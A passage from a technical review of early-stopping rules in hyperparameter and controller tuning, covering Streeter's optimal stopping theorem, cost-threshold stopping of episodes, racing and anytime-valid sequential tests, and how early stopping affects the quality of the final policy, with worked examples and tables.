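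With a discount factor of 0.9, BO-BOS found better policies than GP-UCB in the same number of steps, even when the policies were compared by undiscounted reward. A factor of 0.75 worked less well, because the discounted total then reflects too little of the performance late in the episode. Hyperband reached an average return of only about 2.5. Both Bayesian optimisers did far better than the deep reinforcement learning algorithms in a published benchmark, the best of which reached about 120, although Dai and colleagues note that the task's simplicity may have helped. The result is encouraging for policy tuning, but it required changing the objective to suit the stopping rule.

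A stopping rule's output can also be used as data. *Bayesian Optimization with Binary Auxiliary Information* (Zhang, Dai and Low, 2019) runs a setting for a few epochs, records only whether a stopping rule classifies it as promising, and fits a surrogate to these quick yes-or-no results together with the full scores. For a policy, the yes-or-no result could be whether a setting looks promising in one environment, and the full score could be its success rate across many.

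### The fastest way to reach a target

BO-BOS requires the user to choose $K_1$, $K_2$ and $c$. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (Streeter, 2019) studies a simpler problem in which the goal determines the right trade-off. The goal is to reach a target score as soon as possible. The tuner draws settings at random, the distribution of learning curves they produce is known, and any trial can be paused and resumed at any time.

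For a stopping rule $\tau$, let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that a trial under this rule reaches the target, and $c(\tau)$ the trial's expected cost, including the cost of trials that the rule abandons. Streeter's theorem is that the best strategy applies a single rule to one new setting after another until a trial succeeds. The best rule has the highest ratio of success probability to cost,

$$r^* = \max_\tau \frac{q(\tau)}{c(\tau)},$$

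and the expected time to success is $1/r^*$.

The proof begins with the expected time $T$ for repeating any one rule. The first trial costs $c$ on average, and with probability $1-q$ it fails and the tuner is back at the start. Therefore

$$T = c + (1-q)\,T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{c}{q}.$$

It remains to show that no other strategy is faster, however cleverly it switches between trials. Consider what such a strategy does with setting $j$ alone. Scores from other settings may influence when it runs, pauses or abandons this trial, but they are independent of setting $j$'s curve, so they act only as random choices. The strategy therefore treats setting $j$ according to some randomised stopping rule, with success probability $q_j$ and expected cost $c_j$. By the definition of $r^*$, $q_j \le r^* c_j$. A strategy with a finite expected time must eventually succeed, and only one trial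 can be the first to do so, so the $q_j$ add up to 1. Summing over all settings gives

$$1 = \sum_j q_j \;\le\; r^* \sum_j c_j = r^* \times \text{expected total cost}.$$

The expected total cost is thus at least $1/r^*$, which is what repeating the best rule achieves.

### A worked example

Suppose a full trial takes 100 episodes and 5 percent of random settings reach the target. The tuner can look at each trial after 20 episodes and continue only the most promising ones. The table compares two such rules with running every trial to the end. In the last column, preparing each new setting takes as long as running 20 episodes.

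| Rule | Expected cost of a trial, $c$ | Success probability, $q$ | Expected time, $c/q$ | Expected time with set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every trial | 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Continue 30% of trials, including 80% of winners | 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 | 0.04 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Continue 10% of trials, including 40% of winners | 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28 | 0.02 | 1,400 | 2,400 |

The 30 percent rule discards one winner in five but still nearly halves the expected time. The 10 percent rule shortens trials further, but it discards too many winners, and once set-up time is included it is no faster than finishing every trial.

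The theorem also gives the threshold for each decision. After the look, finishing a trial takes 80 more episodes. Spending those episodes on new trials under the 30 percent rule would give about a 7.3 percent (80/1,100) chance of success, so a trial should continue only if its own chance is higher. Suppose the chance of success is 20 percent for the top 10 percent of trials, 10 percent for the next 20 percent, and 1.4 percent for the rest. Then only the trials in the last group should stop.

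If a trial had only 20 episodes left, the threshold would be 1.8 percent. As Streeter points out, the best rule stops a trial when starting again offers a better return for the same number of episodes. This can happen before the rule is nearly certain that the trial will fail.

This reasoning suggests how to choose $K_1$ in BO-BOS. In the simplified case where only the last epoch is informative and we ignore declarations of success, BO-BOS finishes a trial if $K_1 p$ exceeds the cost of the remaining epochs. The two methods then agree if $K_1/c$ equals the expected time to find a better setting from scratch. That time grows as the incumbent improves, which is another reason to raise $K_1$ during the search.

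The search can take longer than the expected time. Under the 30 percent rule, 25 trials use about 1,100 episodes, and the chance that all 25 fail is 36 percent. For a fixed controller, the target should apply to an average over the full trial, because a single lucky episode could otherwise end the search.

### Finding the best rule

To compute the best rule, Streeter replaces the ratio with a profit. Suppose each success earns 1 and each episode costs $r$, so a trial under rule $\tau$ earns $q(\tau) - r\,c(\tau)$ on average. Some rule makes a profit exactly when $r$ is below $r^*$, so repeatedly halving the range of possible prices quickly locates $r^*$. In the example, the 30 percent rule earns 0.0048 per trial at a price of 0.0008 and loses 0.004 at a price of 0.001. It breaks even at 0.04/44, or about 0.00091.

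With recorded learning curves, the algorithm needs only one backward pass for each penalty for continuing a trial. The curves form a tree that branches wherever their scores differ. Starting at the ends of the branches, the algorithm calculates whether the gain from continuing at each point would exceed the penalty, and cuts off the branches where it would not. The calculation is much like backward induction in BO-BOS, but uses recorded curves instead of simulated ones.

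### The link to the Gittins index

Streeter's rule is a special case of a 1979 result by Gittins about bandit problems in which an arm's state changes only when the player pulls it. An arm's Gittins index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve on that arm. Gittins showed that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the total discounted reward.

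The arms are again settings, a pull runs a setting's trial for one more step, and reaching the target earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the index of a new setting is $r^*$. A trial should stop once its index falls below $r^*$. A new setting with index $r^*$ is always available, so an abandoned trial never becomes worth resuming. The tuner therefore doesn't need to save paused trials, and many machines can apply the rule independently.

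This no longer holds if a surrogate shares information between settings, because a score at one setting can then make an old trial at another look more promising. For this reason, methods like FT-PFN keep paused trials available. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that, when every step has a cost, a step can be worth taking just because it shows which other trial to continue.

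### Streeter's experiments

Streeter recorded full learning curves for two image classifiers, with settings drawn at random. The smaller classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, had 720 curves of 100 steps each, and the larger one, trained on ImageNet, had 128 curves of 200 steps. Replaying the curves let Streeter compare many stopping rules without further training.

A simple baseline ends every trial after the same number of steps. With the best trial length, this roughly halved the time needed to reach the top 1 percent of final accuracies on CIFAR-10. When trials were too short, reaching that target took much longer or became impossible.

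The Bayesian rules divided trials into two to four groups by their current accuracy relative to other trials with the same history, and decided separately for each group whether to stop. Streeter fitted the rules to some of the curves and tested them on the rest. The rules were up to 13 times as fast as random search on CIFAR-10 and up to five times as fast on ImageNet. To reach the top 5 percent on ImageNet, the best rule took about 40 percent as long as a rule that stops every trial below the median.

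These gains require a good prior, which here meant a large collection of curves from the same problem. The figures for the highest targets are also based on few successes, since the top 1 percent of 720 curves is about seven curves and the top 5 percent of 128 is about six.

Streeter then tested four algorithms that start without recorded curves, simulating each more than 4,000 times per problem. One spent half its time on random search to collect curves and the other half applying the best rule fitted to them. Another did the same with the median rule. The other two were Hyperband and a fixed schedule of trial lengths. Hyperband did best on CIFAR-10 but was significantly worse than random search on ImageNet. The two algorithms that collected curves beat random search on both problems when the target was high enough, but none of the four did nearly as well as the rules fitted to recorded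 curves.

Most of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing the curves in advance. Running 720 full trials to learn a stopping rule would exceed most tuning budgets, so the approach suits a tuner who already has curves from similar searches, such as those for an earlier version of the same robot. For a tuner without such curves, Streeter suggests computing the rule from artificial curves drawn from a model like that of Domhan and colleagues. The millions of artificial curves used to train today's pretrained predictors could also serve, if the real curves resemble them.

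## Can a trial be stopped in the middle of an episode or between episodes?

A fixed controller has no learning curve to extrapolate, and Dai and colleagues had to change the objective before BO-BOS could handle a swimming robot's episodes. The tuner can use simpler rules, such as ending an episode if the cart is oscillating wildly after ten seconds, or cancelling a setting's remaining episodes if it fails in the first few. According to the 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, the vast majority of work that tunes controllers with Bayesian optimisation uses fixed-length episodes.

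### Stopping once the cost exceeds the incumbent's

Control engineers often score an episode by adding up a cost at every time step, such as the squared tracking error, so a lower total is better. The method that Stenger and colleagues describe in *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* applies when no step can have a negative cost. It ends an episode at the first step $t$ where

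$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} j_\tau \ge J^*.$$

Here $j_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$ and $J^*$ is the incumbent's total for a complete episode. The rest of the episode can only add to the cost, so if scores are exact, the rule never discards a setting that would have beaten the incumbent.

The table shows accumulated costs for three settings of the cart's gains, with a check every five seconds.

| Setting | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s |
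|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the incumbent | 15 | 20 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| B, oscillates | 30 | 62 | | | | |
| C, responds slowly | 20 | 28 | 48 | 56 | 76 | |

Stopping B saves 20 seconds, but stopping C saves only five. The rule saves little time when most of the cost arises late in the episode. Resetting the machine also reduces the benefit. If a reset takes 30 seconds, stopping B saves a third of the time for that episode instead of two thirds. The rule doesn't work for measures that don't add up over time, such as how long the cart takes to settle.

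Similar rules exist for the tuning of software. *ParamILS* (2014) describes a tool that searches for settings that make an algorithm run fast, and cuts off runs that have already taken too long. On one problem, a basic version of the search found the same solutions up to about ten times as fast with this cut-off.

### What noise does to the guarantee

When scores are noisy, the rule still guarantees that the stopped episode would have ended with a higher cost than the incumbent's recorded one, but not that the setting is worse.

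Suppose the incumbent's true average cost is 80 points, but it recorded 60 in a lucky episode. A new setting has a true average of 70, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points. The new setting's episode has a 69 percent chance of exceeding 60 points and being stopped early. If that episode ran to the end, its cost would still be higher than the incumbent's 60, but the surrogate would receive the full cost, which might show that the setting is promising.

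Averaging over several episodes makes such mistakes less likely. If every trial has ten episodes, the tuner can keep a running total of the cost across them and stop the trial once the total exceeds ten times the incumbent's average. The guarantee then applies to the ten-episode averages, which have less than a third of the noise of a single episode.

### Rewards that make a short episode look good

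Many policies collect rewards instead of costs, and some rewards are positive. A low total halfway through an episode then proves nothing, because the policy may still catch up. Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, therefore compare a new policy with the incumbent at the same point in the episode. Their rule stops the new policy $\theta$ at step $t$ if

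$$\max\{f_t(\theta),\, f_{t-g}(\theta)\} < \min\{f_t(\theta_{\text{best}}),\, f_{t-g}(\theta_{\text{best}})\},$$

where $f_t$ is the total reward after $t$ steps and $g$ is a grace period. On a rising total, this gives a new policy $g$ extra steps to reach the incumbent's level. The rule relies on early totals usually ranking policies correctly, so it can stop a policy that would have won.

Stopping an episode early can also make a bad policy score better than a good one. In one of Arza and colleagues' test problems, a policy has to swing up a pendulum and loses up to 16.27 points at every step. With an episode of 100 steps, a grace period of five steps and an incumbent that loses five points per step, a policy that does nothing loses 16.27 points per step and is stopped at step 8 with a total of −130. The incumbent completes its episode with −500, so the useless policy appears far better.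 Arza and colleagues let only policies that complete their episodes become the incumbent, but the optimiser can still learn from the misleading totals. Adding a constant to every step's reward so that none is negative would fix that too, but they left the rewards unchanged to test the rule without modifying the tasks.

In 30 repeated searches on the pendulum, the rule still cut the median time to reach a score of −10 from over 300 seconds to under 150. On a pole-balancing task it never triggered, because every policy earns one point per step until the pole falls, which ends the episode anyway. It also made no difference on three of six simulated robot tasks. Two of these were walking and hopping tasks whose simulators already ended an episode when the robot fell into an unhealthy position. With that check switched off, the rule saved a lot of time on both.

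Successive halving would be hard to use inside an episode, because a robot can't pause mid-movement while another controller takes over. Arza and colleagues note that even a simulator's state isn't always easy to save and restore.

### Using unfinished episodes in the surrogate

The surrogate predicts the cost of a complete episode, so the tuner can't give it an unadjusted partial cost. Under the rule for non-negative costs, every stopped episode ends with a total just above the incumbent's. B would enter the data with 62 points and look almost as good as A, although its full cost might be twice that. Stenger and colleagues tested three ways to replace the partial cost with a more suitable value. They recalculate this value before choosing each new setting.

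*A pessimistic stand-in* ignores the partial cost and uses only the fact that the episode stopped. A surrogate fitted to complete episodes predicts a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $s$ for the setting, and the stand-in is

$$\hat J = \min\{\max(\mu, J^*) + 3s,\; J_{\max}\},$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the highest cost of any complete episode. If the surrogate predicts 80 points for B with an uncertainty of 15, the stand-in is 125, unless $J_{\max}$ is lower. This steers the search away from B without creating an implausible jump in the surrogate.

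Every setting is scored by its *survival time* instead of its cost. This is how long the setting can run before its accumulated cost reaches the incumbent's total. In the table, A gets 30 seconds, C gets 25 and B gets 10. If a new incumbent finishes with 50 points, it gets 30 seconds, A falls to 25, C falls to 20 and B stays at 10. Longer survival generally goes with lower cost, but Stenger and colleagues expected difficulties with noisy scores, because a surrogate that models survival time can't model the noise in the cost directly.

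*A model of the missing remainder* uses the most information. It divides the episode at the times when earlier episodes stopped and fits a separate Gaussian process to the cost of each section. B is missing the sections from 10 to 25 seconds and from 25 to 30 seconds. C provides data for the first section, and A for both. Suppose the predictions for B are 45 ± 12 and 6 ± 5 points. Adding these to the 62 points already observed gives a predicted total of 113 ± 13. The method draws a random value from this distribution, but never one below 62.

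Stenger and colleagues tried using the predicted total together with its uncertainty instead of drawing a random value, but early results were poor. A large uncertainty can make a stopped setting attractive to try again, but the episode then stops early again, so the uncertainty doesn't shrink.

Hirt, Theiner and Findeisen (2024), in *Time-Series-Informed Closed-loop Learning for Sequential Decision Making and Control*, add elapsed time as an input to the surrogate, so a stopped episode needs no stand-in for its total cost. Its partial cost counts as an exact or noisy observation of the cost up to that time, and the surrogate predicts the total from it. Their method also stops an episode when even an optimistic prediction of its total cost is worse than the best so far. This can happen before the accumulated cost exceeds that best total, which saves more time but depends on the surrogate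 being right. In simulations of one nonlinear control problem, the method matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation with about half the experimental resources.

### Five simulations and a water tank

Stenger and colleagues tested their three methods on five noise-free simulated control problems with one to five parameters, including a cart-and-pendulum problem with four gains. Each search had a budget equivalent to 15 complete episodes per parameter, and they ran ten searches per method on each problem.

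The benchmark was the median final result of random search with early stopping. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached it after 62 percent of the budget, and the model of the missing remainder reached it after 32 percent, which is 48 percent less. The pessimistic stand-in did about as well, although it uses only the fact that an episode stopped. Using survival time was slower than these two methods but faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. All three needed about as many trials as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so the saving came from shorter episodes, and the stand-in values did little harm to the choice of settings.

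The hardware experiment tuned two gains of a controller that pumps water through three connected tanks to keep the last one at a target level. Stenger and colleagues ran eight searches per method, and for early stopping they used only the model of the missing remainder. The early-stopping method reached the reference result in 22 minutes, compared with 34 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It was significantly better between about 15 and 26 minutes, but after about 30 minutes the difference was no longer significant, and the final results were comparable. This is encouraging evidence that the rule tolerates some noise, but it comes from only one machine and a two-parameter problem.

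### Racing between episodes

Between episodes, the tuner can compare complete scores. The simplest rule is to stop testing a setting once it can no longer beat the incumbent, which again can't change the result. Suppose the incumbent succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes. A new setting needs at least 17 successes to beat it, so the tuner can stop after the fourth failure. A setting with a true success rate of 50 percent then takes eight episodes on average instead of 20. Arza and colleagues describe a version of this rule by Bongard, for robots that perform several tasks, that leaves the outcome of a particular evolution strategy unchanged.

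Racing methods stop sooner by accepting some risk. F-Race, as *Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) describes it, runs all remaining candidates on one problem instance after another. For a policy, an instance could be a terrain or a random seed. After each instance, it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates within each instance and uses a Friedman test to check whether their ranks differ more than chance would explain.
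2. If they do, it compares each candidate with the best one and drops those that are significantly worse.
3. It continues until one candidate remains or the instances or budget run out.

If three controllers finish in the same order on every terrain, Friedman's statistic is twice the number of terrains, so it passes the usual 5 percent threshold of 5.99 after three terrains. After a race, iterated racing samples new candidates near the survivors and starts another race. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) explains that iterated racing makes the first comparison only after a minimum number of evaluations, to avoid very early mistakes.

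Choosing by rank can lead to the wrong choice when the goal is the best average. A controller that is slightly better on most terrains but crashes on a few can rank first and still have a lower average score. A t-test compares averages, but it needs enough data. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration* (2022) simulated races between versions of CMA-ES and found that the t-test was often inconclusive even when the true averages were fairly far apart.

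### Why repeated tests raise the error rate

A 5 percent significance test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two equally good settings, provided the tuner runs it once. Repeating the test after more episodes raises the chance of a false positive. Stopping at the first significant result makes this worse, because later episodes can no longer correct a result that was due to luck.

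For normally distributed scores and equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five and 25 percent with 20. If the tuner never stops testing, a false alarm is practically certain under most ordinary tests, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out. The same problem affects races that test after every instance. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) quotes the designers of irace, a widely used racing program, as saying that it uses its tests only "as a selection heuristic" and doesn't try to preserve their significance level.

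### A boundary that allows a test after every episode

N-SCORE, a test by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keeps the error rate below a chosen limit $\alpha$ however often the tuner checks. To decide whether to drop a new setting, the tuner runs it and the incumbent in pairs of episodes, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The evidence against the new setting starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each pair:

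$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{incumbent},n} - r_{\text{new},n})\big].$$

The tuner drops the new setting once $X_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a limit of 5 percent. The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly each pair counts. It may change during the test, but only in response to earlier pairs.

If the new setting is at least as good as the incumbent, the expected score difference is zero or negative, so the expected value of $X$ never rises above 1, even with a rule that stops when $X$ reaches 20. Let $q$ be the probability that $X$ ever reaches 20. The expected value of $X$ on stopping is then at least $20q$, so $20q \le 1$ and $q$ is at most 5 percent.

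When each episode either succeeds or fails, only pairs with different outcomes change the evidence. With $\xi = 0.5$, a pair in which only the incumbent succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a pair in which only the new setting succeeds halves it. These factors give the following boundary.

| Pairs where only the new setting succeeded | Pairs where only the incumbent succeeded, needed to drop the new setting |
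|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 |

Suppose the true success rates are 80 percent for the incumbent and 40 percent for the new setting. The incumbent alone succeeds in 48 percent of pairs and the new setting alone in 8 percent, so the test takes a little over 20 pairs on average. If the rates are 80 and 70 percent instead, the evidence hardly grows when $\xi = 0.5$. The best fixed value, about 0.26, would lead to a decision after roughly 225 pairs. N-SCORE therefore adjusts $\xi$ to the scores so far.

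This standard is demanding for a tuner who planned only 20 episodes per setting. Wrongly dropping one good setting is often acceptable when there are many others to try, so a tuner could raise $\alpha$ to 20 percent. The threshold then falls to 5, and the first comparison takes about a dozen pairs. For the guarantee to hold, the incumbent also needs new episodes, because it became the incumbent partly through high recorded scores, and reusing them would bias the test against the new setting.

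### Recent tests for robot policies

A test can decide sooner if the user fixes the maximum number of episodes in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, STEP, for episodes that succeed or fail. Before the comparison starts, STEP calculates which combinations of successes should end the test at each point, to keep the total chance of a false alarm within a set limit. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary test repeated after every pair of episodes exceeded its 5 percent false-alarm limit.

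The table shows some results for STEP. The limit on false alarms was 5 percent for real robots and 1 percent in simulation.

| Task | Observed success rates | Episodes planned on each side | Episodes needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
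| Stack a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill comparison tested one policy under familiar and unfamiliar conditions, while the others compared two policies. The sequential test detected large differences quickly but had not resolved a difference of eight percentage points after 100 episodes per policy. It is therefore good at removing clearly bad settings early in a search, but much less useful for telling good ones apart near the end.

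More detailed scores can reduce the number of episodes needed. In five simulated tasks with a combined limit of 2,000 episodes, STEP needed 1,280 using only whether each episode succeeded, while N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit for completed subtasks. On real robots, with a combined limit of 500, STEP needed 376 episodes and N-SCORE needed 286.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more than two policies. It divides the permitted error among all pairs and, once the test has separated a pair, passes that pair's share on to the others. In tests with ten artificial policies, separating all 45 pairs took 3,259 episodes, compared with 5,191 with a fixed division. But with seven real robot policies, the top five were still indistinguishable after 5,106 episodes. Their average scores lay between 0.40 and 0.46, so a tuner choosing among them would lose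 little by picking the wrong one.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test to decide whether a retrained policy should replace the old one. After each pair of episodes, the test updates a confidence interval for the difference between the two policies. The interval remains valid under repeated checks. The test accepts the new policy if the whole interval is above zero, rejects it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise continues. If the budget runs out first, the old policy stays. On simulated driving comparisons with known answers, the test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 deteriorations.

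A Bayesian rule can instead base the decision to stop on a probability. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) describes a rule that approves a controller when the probability that it is reliable rises above one threshold, and rejects it when the probability falls below another. BeBOP's 5 percent rule works similarly. Such rules can decide quickly if the prior is good, but they don't guarantee an error rate if the prior is wrong.

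### The conflict with parallel episodes

If all 20 episodes of a trial run at once, they finish together, so stopping between episodes saves nothing. Running them in smaller groups keeps part of the saving. The table assumes a setting with a 50 percent success rate and a rule that stops the trial after four failures.

| Episodes run at once | Average episodes used | Average elapsed time, in episode-lengths |
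|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Groups of five use half as many episodes as running all 20 at once, but take twice as long. Groups of ten save nearly as many episodes and take only slightly longer than a single episode.

The conflict is weaker for rules that stop within an episode. If costs are never negative, the tuner can add up the costs of all 20 running episodes and stop them all once the sum exceeds 20 times the incumbent's average. This requires the simulators to report costs as they run.

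Another option is to give each machine a different setting and run that setting's episodes one after another. Every trial can then stop early, although a Bayesian optimiser has more trials pending when it chooses each new setting. The conflict doesn't arise with a single robot, because it has to run its episodes one at a time.

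## How does early stopping change the quality of the final policy?

Early stopping can worsen the final policy by ending the trial of the best setting, or improve it by freeing compute to try more settings or measure the finalists more carefully. A fair test gives the searches with and without early stopping the same total budget, because comparing them on the same number of settings shows only the harm from early stopping. In Streeter's example, the better stopping rule discarded a fifth of the winners but still nearly halved the expected time to success.

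### How accurate does an early score have to be?

Suppose the budget is 20 full training runs. Without early stopping, the tuner tries 20 random settings and keeps the best. With early stopping, the tuner runs each setting for a fraction $f$ of the full length and finishes only the one with the highest early score. The number of settings $n$ then satisfies

$$nf + (1-f) = 20.$$

If early and final scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then by the selection formula for random search, the chosen setting's expected final score is $\rho\,s\,E(n)$ above average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of final scores. Running 20 settings in full gives $s\,E(20) = 1.87s$. The table shows the correlation at which the two plans are equally good.

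| Length of the early run | Settings tried | Correlation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of a full run | 39 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 64 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 191 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 1,901 | 0.55 |

By this calculation, stopping after about 30 percent of training would improve the result for the three smaller language models that Mahadik and colleagues tested, which had rank correlations above 0.80. It would worsen the result for the two larger models. Finishing the best few trials instead of only one usually lowers the correlation needed for early stopping to help.

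Two recent studies measured the combined effect at equal budgets, both in searches where AI systems look for solutions to a problem. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared ways of dividing the equivalent of five full runs among harnesses, the programs that organise a language model's attempts. Using one harness gave an average score of 82.49 percent, and a mixture of harnesses without early stopping gave 84.54 percent. Mixtures that stopped weak runs early scored between 84.87 and 85.75 percent. Most of the gain over a single harness therefore came from mixing harnesses, and early stopping added between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

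*ROAR* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its rule stops a search early and uses what remains of the 50 iterations for new searches with the same configuration. On a packing problem, this raised the best score by an average of 18.9 points over 115 searches, with a 95 percent interval from 11.6 to 25.6. On a knapsack problem with 37 searches, the average gain was 16.9 points, but the interval included zero.

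### How often does noise eliminate the better setting?

Take two fixed controllers that succeed in 60 and 50 percent of episodes. After $m$ episodes each, the difference between their observed success rates averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{m}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt m}.$$

The better controller therefore looks worse with probability about $\Phi(-\sqrt m/7)$, by the normal approximation. The table also includes a case with nine rivals, each with a true success rate of 50 percent. Ties are broken at random.

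| Episodes each | One rival: the better setting looks worse | Nine rivals: the best setting is not first | Nine rivals: the best setting is not in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 77% | 28% |
| 50 | 16% | 52% | 9% |
| 100 | 8% | 32% | 3% |

When many settings are compared after a short trial, at least one is likely to score well by luck, so keeping only the leader risks discarding the best setting. Keeping the top half is much safer. A wrong elimination removes the better setting permanently, whereas a wrong promotion in ASHA does not.

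Repeated checks raise the risk of dropping the better controller. If the tuner compares the two controllers' running totals after 10, 50 and 100 episodes and drops whichever is behind, the better one has a 40 percent chance of being behind at least once. With a single check after 100 episodes, the chance is 8 percent. Adding the risks at the three checks gives 57 percent, which is too high because the later totals include the earlier episodes.

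Even so, early stopping can reduce the chance of a wrong final choice when the budget is fixed. If the tuner has 1,000 episodes for the ten settings, giving each 100 episodes selects the wrong one 32 percent of the time. The tuner could instead give each setting 50 episodes, drop the worse half, and give the remaining five another 100 each. The best setting then has a 9 percent chance of being dropped halfway. It would fail to come first 20 percent of the time if all ten settings had 150 episodes, so the total chance of a wrong choice is at most 29 percent. The true figure is probably closer to 20 percent, because a best setting dropped after an unlucky start would often have failed to come first anyway.

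### Slow starters and crossing curves

Stopping training runs early can eliminate a good setting even when every score is exact. For example, a policy trained with a small learning rate can improve slowly but reach a higher final score. The table shows two artificial learning curves, $80(1-e^{-t/10})$ for a fast starter and $100(1-e^{-t/40})$ for a slow one, where $t$ is the percentage of training completed.

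| Training completed | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 22 |
| 30% | 76 | 53 |
| 60% | 80 | 78 |
| 100% | 80 | 92 |

The curves cross at about 64 percent of training, so any comparison before that point favours the wrong setting. Running more evaluation episodes at each check only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. If the optimiser also uses these early scores to propose new settings, the search shifts towards settings that learn quickly. Researchers call this *short-horizon bias*.

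*SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, trained policies in a simulator with a standard algorithm's default settings and with three variants that each changed one parameter. After 2.5 million steps, the default and one variant had levelled off, but the other two variants, one with a different learning rate and one with a different discount factor, were still improving.

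How soon a curve levels off also depends on the task. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies 30 times in each of seven environments, changing only the random seed. Improvement stagnated after 31 percent of the run on average in one environment and after 85 percent in another, so a checkpoint that is late enough for one task can be far too early for another. Within most environments, the stagnation point also varied widely between seeds.

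The tuner can avoid some of this bias by making trials use less compute in another way. *Frozen Layers* (2025) trains only some of a network's layers and leaves the others fixed. For the small language models and settings it tested, training 40 percent of the layers ranked the settings almost exactly as full training did. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tunes a small model in place of the large one. The two models' rankings of five random settings differed only by a swap of one adjacent pair, a correlation of 0.90, but five settings are too few to show how reliable this is. Chen and colleagues also found that some large learning rates worked well on the small model but could cause overfitting on the large one.

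### Stopping after one epoch

If the learning curves of the best settings often crossed, very early stopping should do badly. Egele, Mohr and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They recorded learning curves of up to 100 epochs for fully connected neural networks on four regression datasets, with 9 parameters to tune, and 13 classification datasets, with 17 parameters to tune. Each simulated search drew 200 random settings, used a stopping rule to decide how long to train each, and then trained the best three to the end. They repeated every search ten times.

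The simplest rule trained each of the 200 settings for one epoch, then trained the three finalists for 300 epochs in total. The search took 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every setting fully. Full training could test only five settings in 500 epochs.

The one-epoch rule often lost little or no accuracy compared with the much longer searches, but the loss was statistically significant on at least four classification datasets. Egele and colleagues also tried fixed numbers of epochs from 1 to 100. On 16 of the 17 datasets, these offered a better range of trade-offs between training time and accuracy than asynchronous successive halving or either of two methods that extrapolate learning curves.

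LC-PFN, one of the extrapolation methods, sped up most searches in its own paper but saved hardly any epochs here. Egele and colleagues suspect that its predictions were too optimistic, so it continued trials it should have stopped.

They attribute the one-epoch result to the learning curves. On every dataset, some of the settings that ended among the best were also among the best at the start. The rule needs only one such setting among its three finalists, so it can succeed even when it discards many good settings that start slowly. Many settings were also easy to rule out. On three classification datasets, about 80 percent of the networks did worse than always predicting the most common class.

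The result is limited to fairly small networks and random search. Li and colleagues also wrote that, in their experience with Hyperband, aggressive early stopping was generally safe for neural networks. Neither finding covers reinforcement learning, where a policy collects its own data and scores are much less stable.

Later work shows where such a rule would fail. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined the learning curves of 24 methods on 72 datasets, measuring error against the amount of training data instead of the number of epochs. About 14 percent of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or did not show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 28 percent for neural networks and below 2 percent for decision trees. Yan and colleagues then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. Successive halving almost always selected the best method or the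 runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently.

The neural networks evolved in *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* are a clearer counterexample. At the first generation, 93 percent of 180 trials were no better than random guessing, so their scores would have given a stopping rule little basis for ranking them. By generation 3, a low score was much more informative, because 87 percent of the trials still at that level stayed there until the end, while only 13 percent improved later.

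### What happened to the final return in reinforcement learning?

For fixed controllers, early stopping seems to do little harm, and in the water-tank experiment final results were comparable with and without it. Early stopping is harder in reinforcement learning because two runs with the same setting can end very differently. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that even the ranking of algorithms was unclear with three seeds each. With five seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for an average final score was still plus or minus 22 percent of that average.

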